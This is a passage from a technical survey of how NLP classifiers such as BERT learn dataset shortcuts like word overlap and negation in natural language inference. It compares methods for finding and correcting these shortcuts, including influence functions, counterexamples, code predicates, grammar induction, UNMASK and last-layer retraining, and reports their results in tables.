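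The theory guarantees an accurate estimate only if the loss has a single, bowl-shaped minimum and training has reached it. BERT meets neither condition, so *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) checked the estimates by retraining. Removing the 10% of training examples that most supported an NLI prediction lowered the model's confidence in that prediction by 11.6% on average, while removing a random 10% changed it by only 0.1%.

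### Overlap among influential examples

Han and colleagues trained BERT on 10,000 MNLI pairs and traced its predictions on 30 HANS pairs to training examples. In one HANS pair, the premise was "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis was "The secretary encouraged the manager". The model correctly answered "entailment", but the training examples that most supported this answer had nothing to do with managers or passive sentences. One used "Because you're having fun" as both premise and hypothesis. Another paired "Do it now, think 'bout it later" with "Don't think about it now, just do it". A person comparing these examples can notice that they all have high word overlap between premise and hypothesis.

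To measure the pattern, the researchers plotted each training example's influence on a test case against the overlap between its premise and hypothesis. If the model uses overlap, pairs with high overlap should have a strong influence in one direction or the other, depending on their labels. The plot should then be U-shaped, so they fitted the curve

overlap ≈ as² + bs + c

where s is the influence score in standard deviations. A large positive a means that overlap is concentrated among the examples that most support or most oppose the prediction.

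| Test cases | Average a (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|
| HANS pairs the model labeled entailment | 3.28 |
| HANS pairs the model labeled non-entailment | 3.30 |
| 50 ordinary MNLI pairs | 0.65 |
| HANS entailment pairs, original wording | 3.05 |
| The same pairs with "not" added to the hypothesis | 0.53 |

The first two values are almost equal, so overlap still seems to affect the model when it rejects a HANS hypothesis. The value for ordinary MNLI pairs is a fifth as large, and Han and colleagues conclude that the model relies less on overlap there. However, every HANS pair has complete overlap, so the training examples most like it will also tend to have high overlap, even if overlap did not decide the answer. Han and colleagues say that finding a pattern among influential examples is necessary but not sufficient to show that the model used it.

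The test with "not" was meant to show two shortcuts competing. The coefficient for negation rose from −1.13 to 0.27 as the coefficient for word overlap fell. But "The lawyers did not see the professor" also shares fewer words with its premise than "The lawyers saw the professor" does, so adding "not" changes both negation and overlap.

This method can only check a pattern that someone has already thought of, since a program has to calculate it for every training example. A person looking for an unknown shortcut has to read the examples, so it matters a great deal which ones they read. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues, 2021) compared ways of choosing examples for HANS pairs that BERT had wrongly labeled entailment. The table shows the average overlap in the training example that each method ranked first.

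| How the method ranks training examples | Overlap in the top example |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.40 |
| Influence function | 0.43 |
| Product of the two gradients, without the Hessian | 0.43 |
| Representer points, which split the output among training examples | 0.43 |
| Influence function, adjusted for gradient size | 0.55 |
| Angle between the two gradients | 0.55 |
| Distance between the fine-tuned model's representations | 0.56 |
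| Distance between a general sentence model's representations | 0.39 |

The standard influence function does barely better than chance. Training examples with a high loss tend to have large gradients, so they rank near the top for every test case. Adjusting for gradient size solves this problem, while leaving out the Hessian makes almost no difference. Measuring distance in the fine-tuned model works as well as any other method and takes less than 0.0001 seconds per test case, compared with about five minutes for an influence function that covers BERT's top five layers. The comparison in the table used only the last layer, so a fuller influence function might do better. Distance shows only which examples the model represents similarly, and those examples may not have affected the prediction.

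Even well-chosen examples can be hard to interpret. In the study described earlier, in which nine graduate students looked for planted words, Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tested influential training examples. Students who saw these examples without highlights found only 3.7% of the planted words, and most gave up early. Those who saw highlights on the misclassified reviews found 31.6%. Combining the two methods, by retrieving influential training examples and highlighting the words that contribute most to their influence, raised accuracy to 47.0%.

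The combination might also help people notice overlap. Unlike a HANS pair, a training pair usually has some hypothesis words that are not in the premise, so highlights that fall only on the shared words are a clue. When the method retrieved examples by distance, the most strongly highlighted word appeared in both sentences up to 80.9% of the time, compared with 16.7% for a random choice. With the adjusted influence function, the figure was at most 39.5%. Nobody tested whether people could infer the overlap rule from these highlights, and a good NLI model would often rely on shared words too.

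Influential training examples revealed one pattern that had not been reported before. Pezeshkpour and colleagues examined errors on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, and noticed that the most influential training examples often had the same form as the test question. For instance, "Is that basil the same as sweet basil?" was an influential example for "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?". To check whether the model relied on this form, they changed questions from "Is X the same as Y?" to "Is X different from Y?", which should reverse every answer. Only 23% of the model's answers changed.

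### Rating influential examples

Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *HILDIF*, built a correction method around influential examples. It has six steps:

1. The researchers fine-tune BERT on a two-label version of MNLI.
2. They choose five anchor cases from MNLI's validation set, either at random or by hand. The handpicked anchors all show the overlap or subsequence pattern.
3. For each anchor, FastIF finds the 10 or 20 training examples that would most reduce the model's loss on that anchor if they had more weight.
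4. The user compares each example with its anchor and gives it a score from 1 ("very different") to 5 ("very similar"). "Similar" means that the two share the same shortcut pattern.
5. A program makes ten copies of the example for each point in the score, so a score of 3 produces 30 copies. It varies the wording with synonyms or by translating the text into another language and back, and keeps the label.
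6. The researchers fine-tune the model again on these copies.

With 20 examples per anchor, the user gives 100 scores, and the model gets between 1,000 and 5,000 new examples. If overlap points to the wrong label for an anchor, the most helpful training examples should include some of MNLI's rare counterexamples. When the user gives these a high score, the model gets more examples like them, and the user does not have to describe what they have in common with the anchor.

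The table shows percent accuracy on HANS with 20 examples per anchor, averaged over three training runs. Each cell lists accuracy on entailment pairs first, then on non-entailment pairs.

| Anchors | Human scores | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | no | 99.56 / 0.98 | 100.00 / 1.30 | 99.02 / 5.74 |
| Random | no | 98.10 / 2.40 | 98.89 / 3.90 | 96.20 / 17.01 |
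| Random | yes | 98.12 / 2.06 | 98.51 / 4.20 | 97.22 / 19.21 |
| Handpicked | no | 99.32 / 3.76 | 99.20 / 4.01 | 94.99 / 32.34 |
| Handpicked | yes | 92.70 / 20.76 | 99.24 / 18.80 | 90.82 / 41.58 |

With handpicked anchors and human scores, average accuracy across all of HANS rises from 51.1% to 60.7%. Without the scores, it rises to 55.6%. That version treats every example as if it had scored 5, so it makes the maximum number of copies. The scores must therefore help by limiting copies of unrelated examples, not by adding data.

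Human scores make little difference when the anchors are random. Zylberajch and colleagues suggest that random examples are hard to compare because they often fit several shortcut patterns or none. Good results therefore depend on someone knowing the shortcut well enough to pick anchors that show it. The only user was an expert, so the experiment does not show how well other people would do. Even the best version of the model scores below the 50% expected from guessing on all three groups of non-entailment pairs.

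It is also unclear how much the influence function contributes. Guo and colleagues had already corrected a model by fine-tuning it on helpful training examples, using anchors from HANS itself. Accuracy on HANS rose by more than 5.8 points, but fine-tuning on the anchors alone produced more than half of that gain. Accuracy on the lexical overlap group did not improve, although the loss fell. Zylberajch and colleagues did not test whether copies of their five anchors would have worked as well as copies of the 100 influential examples.

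### Adding counterexamples

Someone who already knows the shortcut can write counterexamples directly or generate them from templates. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI. This worked well, but the added pairs came from the same templates as the test pairs, so the models could have memorized the templates. To check this, the researchers left some templates out of the training data and tested BERT on them.

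With the added training data, BERT did well on withheld sentences that begin with an adverb, such as "certainly" or "probably", even though these two words have opposite effects on the label. But it scored 0% on withheld passive sentences where entailment holds, down from 100% for the original model. The added data still contained passive premises labeled non-entailment, so the counterexamples had probably replaced the original shortcut with a new one, that a passive premise means non-entailment.

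McCoy and colleagues also ran tests on the separate set of comparisons where BERT had made the same kind of error. Training on HANS-like pairs helped a great deal with short sentences but only modestly with long ones, possibly because most HANS sentences are short.

Far fewer counterexamples can be enough. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) created counterexamples by swapping the subject and object of MNLI sentences. For example, they turned "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" into the false hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to the training set and fine-tuned BERT 15 times for each size.

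Adding 1,215 pairs to the training set raised accuracy on the non-entailment pairs in the overlap group from 28% to 73%, while accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. On HANS pairs that swap subject and object, the model scored 53% with 101 added pairs and 100% with 405, about 0.1% of the training set.

The swapped sentences also helped with other constructions. Given a premise like "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", BERT correctly rejected hypotheses like "The doctors saw the manager" in 41% of cases before the swaps were added, and in 89% with the largest set of swaps. A few examples of a different construction should not have helped so much if BERT had not already learned the grammar these sentences require. The added pairs seem to have taught it to use that grammar for NLI, as McCoy and colleagues had suspected.

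However, accuracy on false hypotheses with passive premises reached only 13%, and training with passive counterexamples led to 1%. Subsequence pairs improved much less than overlap pairs. The model also made more errors on overlap pairs where entailment does hold, so part of the improvement came from answering "entailment" less often. As a control, the researchers shuffled the words of both sentences and assigned random labels. This did not help, so scrambled text cannot replace examples in which a change of structure alters the meaning.

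### What an example leaves ambiguous

A person who adds the pair about the El Grecos wants to teach the model that word order matters. But the pair also fits the rules that a hypothesis beginning with a number is false and that nothing can contain a collection. Someone has to add other examples to rule these out.

Even carefully edited examples can be misleading. A common way to produce counterexamples is to ask people to change as little of an existing example as possible while reversing its label. Suppose that y is the label, written as +1 or −1, and f is the value of some feature that the edit leaves alone. Across the original example and its edited copy, the link between f and the label is

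f × y + f × (−y) = 0

If f is a shortcut, this is what the person wants, because the feature no longer predicts the label. But the same calculation applies to any legitimate feature that the edit leaves alone. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives an example in which the premise mentions two children eating pizza. An annotator changes "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis to reverse the label. The model can learn from this to check only the verb, and may then fail when someone changes "two" to "three".

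Joshi and He analyze the problem in a simple linear model in which the valid features and the shortcut are equally strong. Adding edited examples makes the model worse than adding none if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the valid signal. They found a similar problem with real text. They trained RoBERTa on 1,400 SNLI examples, either all unedited or 700 originals and 700 copies with one type of edit, and tested it on several types of edits. The table shows accuracy in percent.

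| Training data | Test: words replaced | Test: text inserted | Test: quantities changed | Test: negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Words replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Text inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on word replacements or insertions improves accuracy on that type of edit but reduces it on the other types shown. Training on replacements of whole phrases, a broader kind of edit, carries over better to other types. When Joshi and He kept the size of the training set fixed but included more types of edit, accuracy on MNLI increased.

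They also found that counterexamples written by crowdworkers for NLI strengthened the overlap shortcut. The pizza example suggests why. "Eating" appears in the premise and "drinking" does not, so the edit that makes the hypothesis false also reduces the overlap. Both versions then fit a rule that predicts entailment for high overlap and non-entailment for low overlap. To contradict this rule, the edit has to change the meaning without introducing new words, as swapping the subject and object does. A general request for minimal edits does not ensure this.

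People may write better counterexamples if they first work out what the model is doing wrong. *Which Spurious Correlations Impact Reasoning in NLI Models?* (Chan, Amini and El-Assady, 2023) presents a program for this purpose. It shows an example that is difficult for the model next to similar examples with different labels, so that the user can look for a shared pattern. GPT-3 then generates counterexamples, which the user can revise after seeing how difficult they are for the model.

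In one case, the premise was that a man wearing only red pants does a trick on a ladder, and the hypothesis was that he is wearing a black shirt. The model answered "neutral", although "only" rules out the shirt. Chan and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to call any hypothesis with extra details neutral, a shortcut that depends on how the two sentences relate rather than on any single word. They used the program themselves and did not retrain a model on the results, so it is unknown whether the new examples would correct the fault.

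Language models can now write counterexamples without a person revising each one. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) began with two-word phrases that predict a label in SNLI. For example, every hypothesis containing "nobody is" was labeled contradiction. GPT-5 mini edited the premises so that the same hypotheses would need a different label, and two language models checked the results. Román Jaimes then trained a small model on 14,631 of these counterexamples along with their originals.

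The main measure, how often the model labeled both an original and its edited version correctly, rose from 63.5% to 81.0%. Accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs fell from 89.4% to 84.1% when training used only the originals and their counterexamples, but reached 88.4% when training also included an equal number of randomly chosen SNLI pairs. The same procedure produced the training counterexamples and the test pairs, so the model may have learned some patterns typical of the language model that wrote them. The method also targets phrases in the hypothesis, which word-level feedback can already express. Targeting overlap would require giving the language model different instructions.

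Without such instructions, generated examples tend to reproduce the original pattern. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, a Llama-2 model trained on MNLI generated about 1.8 million new pairs. Complete overlap was more common in these pairs than in MNLI, and "entailment" was the right label for about 92% of the pairs with complete overlap, compared with 90% in MNLI. Further training on the generated pairs did not consistently reduce or increase reliance on overlap.

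The researchers also selected a deliberately biased set, in which all the entailment pairs had complete overlap and none of the others did. Training on this set pushed accuracy on HANS pairs with overlap but no entailment towards zero. Adding many new examples therefore helps only if they break the link between the shortcut and the label.

### Changing the shortcut at test time

Counterexamples can also be useful without retraining. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, create several versions of each input that differ only in the shortcut. They then average the model's predictions:

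f(x) = Σₛ wₛ M(τ(x, s))

Here x is the input, s is a possible value of the shortcut, and τ(x, s) is the input edited to have that value. M is the model's predicted probability, and the weights wₛ add up to 1. If the shortcut is a person's gender, the model scores two versions of a biography, one about a man and one about a woman. The weighted average of the two predictions is the same whichever version the user submitted, provided that the edits change nothing else and the weights don't depend on the original gender.

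Averaging does not remove the shortcut from any single prediction, but it applies the same distortion to every input. In the researchers' theoretical setting, the shortcut adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a label:

λ(s) = log [P(s | y = 1) / P(s | y = 0)]

If a value occurs in 95% of the examples of one label and 5% of the other, it multiplies or divides the odds by 19. Once every input has been tried with all the same values, these shifts can no longer change which inputs rank higher, although the probabilities may still be wrong.

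In one test, language models judged whether solutions to math problems were correct. Each problem ended with a statement that the user thought the solution was correct, thought it was incorrect, or was unsure. In the other test, the models had to distinguish attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, with gender as the shortcut. The researchers fine-tuned six models on data in which the shortcut strongly predicted the label, then tested them on data in which the relation was reversed. The table gives the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5.

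| Models | Task | Original input | Average over edits, equal weights | Trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Mathematics | 0.062 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| Fine-tuned | Occupation | 0.271 | 0.913 | 0.938 |
| Not fine-tuned | Mathematics | 0.113 | 0.609 | – |
| Not fine-tuned | Occupation | 0.762 | 0.792 | – |

Here, averaging worked about as well as retraining on balanced data. It did worse on mathematics when the researchers fine-tuned the models only to predict the label, scoring 0.676 against 0.791 for balanced training.

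Matton and colleagues note that averaging a judge's verdicts over different orders of the answers is a special case of their method. The method works well for position, because a program can swap two answers without changing a word. Length is harder, since padding or cutting a text may alter its content. Overlap is harder still, because although an editor could reduce it by paraphrasing the hypothesis, creating complete overlap while preserving the meaning is not always possible. The researchers did not test such a case.

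This form of feedback avoids the ambiguity of a single counterexample because the person states which property should not matter and lists its possible values. But the person has to know the shortcut in advance, and the editor has to change that property without changing the right answer. The model stays the same, so it will use the shortcut again whenever someone runs it without the edits.

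## Feedback as rules and executable tests

A person who has recognized a shortcut can also define it in code as a predicate, a small program that returns true or false for any input text. Several of the shortcuts that people cannot express by marking words need only one line of code. In the table, `words(t)` is the list of words in a text, in lowercase and without punctuation. `phrase(t)` joins these words into one string, with a space between them and at both ends.

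| Shortcut | Predicate |
|---|---|
| Full overlap | `set(words(hypothesis)) <= set(words(premise))` |
| Contiguous subsequence | `phrase(hypothesis) in phrase(premise)` |
| Length | `len(words(text)) >= 100` |
| Position in a list | `answers.index(candidate) == 0` |

The symbol `<=` means "is a subset of", and `in` checks whether the first string occurs inside the second. The spaces at the ends stop "he danced" from matching part of "she danced". The position predicate takes a list of answers and one candidate, and is true if the candidate comes first in the list.

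The overlap predicate is true and the subsequence predicate is false for the premise "The judge paid the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". Both are true for the premise "The senator near the lawyer danced" and the hypothesis "The lawyer danced". Neither predicate depends on particular words such as "judge" or "lawyer", so each also covers pairs whose words the person has never seen.

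A predicate only picks out examples. To turn it into feedback, the person adds that the property should not help to predict the label. If b(x) is 1 when the predicate is true and 0 when it is false, this means that for every label y

P(y | b(x) = 1) = P(y | b(x) = 0)

In MNLI, label frequencies differ greatly between pairs with full overlap and pairs without it. A developer can use the predicate to select training examples so that each label is equally common in both groups, but MNLI has few non-entailment pairs with full overlap to select from.

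A predicate for a syntactic template needs a tagger, a program that assigns a part of speech to each word. Shaib and colleagues wrote their templates with the 57 tags of spaCy, a language-processing library. If `tags(text)` returns a text's tags, the test `tags(text) == ["adverb", "verb", "proper noun", "verb"]` is true for both "Where is Paris located?" and the meaningless "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", as long as the tagger labels the nonsense as intended. A predicate for the constituent heuristic needs a full parser, because the heuristic depends on the premise's parse tree. Any tagging or parsing error becomes an error in the predicate.

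*Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) builds a query language from such parts for analyzing the errors of question-answering models. Queries can test a text's length, its opening words, its parts of speech and the share of its words that recur in another text. Because a query runs on the whole dataset, it can also show that a belief about a model is mistaken. Four of the ten experts in the study suspected that a model went wrong when the passage contained a second entity of the right type, such as another number. A query found 192 errors that fit this description. But the model answered 79% of questions correctly when the passage contained such an entity, almost the same as the 80% for all questions whose answer was a named entity. When the researchers replaced the wrongly chosen entity in those 192 cases with a meaningless symbol, the model switched to the right answer in 48% of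 them.

### Finding patterns with a grammar

Someone has to suspect a pattern before writing a predicate for it. *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* describes an automatic search for patterns. A grammar is a set of rules that build sentences step by step, for example by expanding a noun phrase into an article and a noun. In this method, a program learns the rules from the dataset without using the labels.

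For NLI, a single tree generates both the premise and the hypothesis, and its leaves are pairs of words. The leaf man/person means that "man" in the premise corresponds to "person" in the hypothesis. The leaf ε/tall, where ε is an empty slot, means that the hypothesis adds the word "tall".

The program finds the most probable tree for every sentence pair and lists all the complete branches. Each branch works as a predicate that is true if a pair's tree contains it. The program then ranks the branches by mutual information:

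I(Z; Y) = Σ p(y, z) log [p(y, z) / (p(y) p(z))]

Z is 1 if the tree contains the branch and 0 otherwise, Y is the label, and the sum runs over all combinations of their values. The sum is 0 if the branch has no connection with the label. It is highest for branches that are both common and predictive, so a rare branch ranks low even if it always appears with the same label.

The NLI findings come from about 65,000 SNLI pairs, split evenly across the three labels. The table shows some of the top patterns, grouped by type.

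| Pattern | Example | Pairs | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject replaced by an opposite | man/woman | 1,235 | contradiction (91.1%) |
| Verb replaced by an incompatible one | standing/sitting | 695 | contradiction (92.6%) |
| Adjective added | ε/tall | 1,945 | neutral (72.1%) |
| Verb repeated | walking/walking | 1,326 | entailment (68.4%) |
| Subject repeated or made more general | a man/a person | 9,009 | entailment (45.7%) |

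When the researchers checked only whether both words were present, not how they lined up, the patterns matched more pairs but predicted the label less well.

BERT's errors followed the same patterns. Among pairs with an incompatible verb, it scored 99.4% when the label was contradiction and 55.6% when it was not. The researchers also edited pairs so that the pattern pointed to the wrong label. For example, one premise describes two black dogs on a beach, and the edited hypothesis says the dogs are playing with a white ball. The colors describe different things, so the hypothesis doesn't contradict the premise. For 71.1% of the pairs that BERT had originally classified correctly, at least one such edit made it answer "contradiction".

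Sentence length is the main practical limit. The time to parse a pair grows with the cube of each sentence's length, so doubling both lengths multiplies the time by 64. The researchers therefore kept only pairs whose lengths in words multiply to less than 225, such as 14 and 16. About 80% of SNLI pairs meet this limit, but a pair of news articles would be far too long.

The form of the grammar is another limit. A single tree suits SNLI, where the hypothesis is often a light rewrite of the premise, but not two sentences with very different structures. A branch also describes only one part of a pair, so it can record that "walking" recurs, but not how many words recur in total or whether a text has 100 words.

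### Proposing and testing predicates with UNMASK

*UNMASK* uses a language model instead of a grammar to suggest patterns, so a candidate can be anything that fits in a line of Python. GPT-4o reads 5,000 MNLI pairs without their labels, in batches of 40, and proposes up to five patterns per batch, each with a description and a predicate. Qwen3-32B checks whether each predicate matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites the faulty ones. Of 625 proposals, 172 remained after this check and the removal of near-duplicates.

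A statistical filter then runs each predicate on the pairs and measures how strongly it predicts each label, using the odds ratio. This is the odds of a label when the pattern is present divided by its odds when the pattern is absent. Pairs with a word such as "always" in the premise and one such as "never" in the hypothesis are contradictions 83% of the time, or odds of about 5 to 1. For other pairs, the odds of contradiction are about 1 to 2, so the odds ratio is 10. To pass, a predicate needs an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and a statistically significant result after correction for the large number of tests. It must meet both conditions again on a held-out 30% of the pairs, which removes many patterns that looked predictive by chance. A score that combines strength, frequency and precision determines the final ten.

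These tests describe the data, and a trained classifier may not use every pattern in its data. The next stage first checks whether the classifier predicts a pattern's usual label too often on pairs where that label is wrong. All ten predicates passed this check. GPT-4o then edits pairs to remove the pattern while keeping the right label the same. The predicate confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited pair without seeing the original label. If x is the original pair, x′ the edited one and y the label that the pattern predicts, the effect is

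fall = p(y | x) − p(y | x′)

where p is the classifier's probability. A predicate counts as confirmed if the average fall is more than 3 percentage points and statistically significant. The falls in the table appear to be BERT's.

| The predicate is true when … | Predicted label | Odds ratio | Fall (points) | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the sentences share more than two words | entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | both models |
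| they share over half the words of the shorter sentence | entailment | 3.18 | 13.2 | both models |
| their Jaccard similarity is above 0.4 | entailment | 3.08 | 11.4 | both models |
| the hypothesis has a negation word | contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | both models |
| only one sentence has "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" | contradiction | 5.58 | 8.6 | both models |
| the hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | both models |
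| the premise has "there", "was", "is" or "are" and the hypothesis "no" or "none" | contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | BERT |
| the premise has "and", "but" or "however" and the hypothesis "never" or "always" | contradiction | 3.35 | 6.7 | BERT |
| both have a word such as "all" or "never", but only one has a negative one | contradiction | 8.05 | 10.1 | BERT |
| the premise has "always", "all" or "every" and the hypothesis "never", "none" or "no" | contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | neither |

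The tests confirmed nine of the ten predicates on BERT and six on RoBERTa, with the same result in all three training runs of each model. Feedback on single words could not have expressed most of the ten predicates, because nine depend on both sentences and only the negation predicate amounts to a list of words to ignore.

The strongest correlation in the data was the one that failed the test on both models. This supports testing the classifier separately, but it does not show that BERT ignores the pattern. That test had only 27 edited pairs, and the average fall of 7.4 points was larger than for two predicates that passed.

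One human reviewer checked 50 of the edited NLI pairs and found that 45 had kept their label. The predicates can also accept superficial edits. In one example, a hypothesis that no one knows how to build pagodas was edited to say that temples "cannot" take this form because the style is "unknown". The negation predicate is now false because its word list includes "can't" but not "cannot", yet the sentence is still negative. Edits like this could make a classifier seem less dependent on negation than it is. GPT-4o also removes all the patterns it can from a pair at once, so the measured fall may include the effects of several patterns and overstate the classifier's dependence on any one of them.

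### Retraining the last layer on balanced groups

The confirmed predicates can also help correct the classifier. The last layer of a neural network weighs the features computed by earlier layers to produce a score for each label. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a network can learn the features it needs and still give a shortcut too much weight in the last layer. They trained an image classifier to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds on pictures whose background matched the bird type 95% of the time. Accuracy in the worst group (a combination of bird type and background) was 73.8%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain gray, worst-group accuracy rose to 93.7%, which showed that the network had learned to recognize the birds even though the backgrounds could still mislead it.

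They fix this by training the network normally, then replacing its last layer with one fitted on a small set in which all groups are the same size. In this set, the background is unrelated to the kind of bird, so relying on it does not help the new layer. The procedure is fast because the rest of the network stays unchanged. The balanced set works much better if it consists of examples the network has not trained on.

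The method requires each example to be assigned to a group, which predicates can do without human annotators. For each confirmed predicate, *UNMASK* forms one group for every combination of a label with the pattern's presence or absence, then takes equal numbers of examples from each. On MNLI, this makes six groups per predicate.

The table compares this approach with the original method by accuracy, in percent, in the worst test group. CivilComments contains online comments labeled toxic or neutral, and its test groups depend on which demographic groups a comment mentions. MNLI's test groups combine the label with the presence of negation.

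| Source | Data | Model | Groups for retraining | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirichenko and colleagues | MNLI | BERT | negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | CivilComments | BERT | human annotations | 55.6 | 70.1 |
| *UNMASK* | CivilComments | BERT | predicates | 59.0 | 71.8 |
| *UNMASK* | CivilComments | RoBERTa | predicates | 55.7 | 72.1 |
| *UNMASK* | MNLI | BERT | predicates | 62.1 | 37.9 |
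| *UNMASK* | MNLI | RoBERTa | predicates | 71.3 | 70.9 |

On CivilComments, groups from predicates worked as well as groups from human annotations. On MNLI, they did not help RoBERTa and made BERT much worse. BERT also lost 3.4 points on ordinary MNLI pairs.

*UNMASK* attributes the failure to the NLI patterns, which are spread over three labels and may be too complex for a new last layer to reweight. The features needed to correct them may also be missing from that layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) note in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important information before the last layer, and report better results on several benchmarks when they used features from all layers. Another possible cause is that the balanced groups came from the training data, which Kirichenko and colleagues had found to be a poor choice.

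### Accuracy on HANS

The largest improvement on HANS came from using the predicates in a different training method, product of experts. A small bias-only model predicts the label from the predicates' values, and the main model learns little from pairs whose labels the small model already predicts. A version that also gives more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.41% to 64.99% and RoBERTa's from 74.48% to 78.56%. Accuracy on the non-entailment pairs shows where the models improved (in percent, averaged over three runs).

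| Model | Training | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | ordinary | 9.5 | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| BERT | product of experts | 54.3 | 15.3 | 29.0 |
| BERT | weighted product of experts | 55.5 | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| RoBERTa | ordinary | 80.5 | 30.2 | 40.7 |
| RoBERTa | weighted product of experts | 90.2 | 39.8 | 55.2 |

BERT improved most on the overlap group but still accepted about four in five false subsequence hypotheses. The ten final predicates count shared words but don't check their order. A predicate for subsequences would fit on one line, but the final ten didn't include one.

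To measure how much the predicates contributed, the researchers trained BERT with the unweighted product of experts, using features from simpler sources, including the ten single words most strongly associated with a label.

| Features for the bias-only model | HANS, all pairs (%) | HANS, overlap non-entailment (%) | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 52.4 | 9.5 | 3 |
| Single words | 60.5 | 40.1 | 1 |
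| Single words that passed the statistical filter | 60.5 | 39.6 | 1 |
| Patterns from a language model, unfiltered | 60.5 | 39.9 | 1 |
| *UNMASK*'s predicates | 63.8 | 54.3 | 3 |

The predicates score 14 points higher than single words on the overlap pairs, but this lead is uncertain. Their three runs scored 50.86%, 74.74% and 37.42%, with a standard deviation of 18.9 points, and the lowest is below all three simpler sources, each of which had only one run. If the scores are in the same order as the paper's list of random seeds, the run that used the same seed as the simpler sources scored 50.86%, which reduces the lead to about 11 points.

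A list of single words cannot express the overlap shortcut, yet using one in the bias-only model raised accuracy on the overlap pairs from 9.5% to 40.1%. That gain is about two-thirds of the gain from predicates. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the training method, which reduces the influence of easy examples, rather than from naming the right pattern.

On CivilComments, where every source had three runs, the best one depended on the training method. With last-layer retraining, predicates reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.8%, compared with 68.2% for filtered single words. With product of experts, unfiltered single words reached 69.3%, compared with 66.0% for predicates.

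### Patterns that are hard to write as code

Topic and style have no simple definition in terms of words and counts, and *UNMASK* lists both among the shortcuts it cannot find. A predicate could call a separate topic classifier, just as a template predicate calls a tagger, but the classifier's mistakes would carry over to the predicate.

A failure to find a predicate is also hard to interpret. The researchers applied the discovery stage to RewardBench2, whose questions come with preferred and rejected answers. In the part about following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate predicates passed the statistical filter. Either those answers contain no superficial clue to which one people preferred, or they contain one that the predicates cannot express.

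Asking a language model to apply a written description would avoid the need for code but would be somewhat less reliable. When Qwen3-32B judged whether simple patterns were present, its answers matched the code's in 93.9% of cases. For conditions that involved "and" or "not", they matched in 84.8%.

### Deciding which correlations are shortcuts

A predicate can be true of the data, predict the label and affect the classifier without being a shortcut. *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* contrasts two positions from earlier work. One is that any correlation between a label and a simple feature, such as a single word, is spurious. The other is that such correlations arise naturally in language, and that telling which are harmful requires knowledge of the subject. The grammar method produces a list of patterns, which a person reviews to decide which are shortcuts.

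The editing test in *UNMASK* partly automates the choice. For film reviews, the statistical filter selected words such as "terrible" and "excellent", which are part of the task. The test confirmed none of the 13 predicates it could check on two review datasets, because BERT's predictions barely changed when edits removed the words but kept the sentiment.

On CivilComments, however, the test confirmed a predicate for insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing the pattern lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 66.8 points, the largest effect of any predicate. Many people would consider insults a good reason to call a comment toxic, but the test measures only how much a classifier relies on a pattern, not whether it should. The pipeline treats every confirmed predicate as a shortcut, so it then retrains the classifier on groups in which insults carry no information about toxicity.

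The same issue arises with refusals in RewardBench2. In its safety questions, the odds that an answer was the preferred one were 25.5 times as high if it contained an apology. A reward model that always favors apologies has learned a shortcut, but declining a harmful request is often the right answer. Only someone who knows the model's purpose can decide how far it should follow this pattern.

### Whether non-programmers could write predicates

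In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024), Wang, Yurechko and colleagues asked 37 people with no programming experience to build filters for YouTube comments. Each person spent 15 minutes on each of three methods: labeling examples, writing rules and instructing a language model. The rules were lists of phrases to include or exclude, which users could combine with "and".

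Non-programmers could use such rules with some success. The comments their rules removed were as likely to be unwanted as those removed by the language model, and more likely than those removed by a classifier trained on their labels. But the rules' recall, the share of unwanted comments that a filter catches, was 23 points lower than the language model's.

One participant wanted to remove personal attacks on organizations and wrote one list of attacks and another of organizations. Requiring a phrase from each list did not work, because the participant could not specify that the attack had to be aimed at the organization. Marking words in NLI has the same limitation, and a form with boxes for phrases does not remove it. A menu of ready-made tests for length, order and overlap would let people express more, but not this relation, because it depends on the meaning of the sentence.

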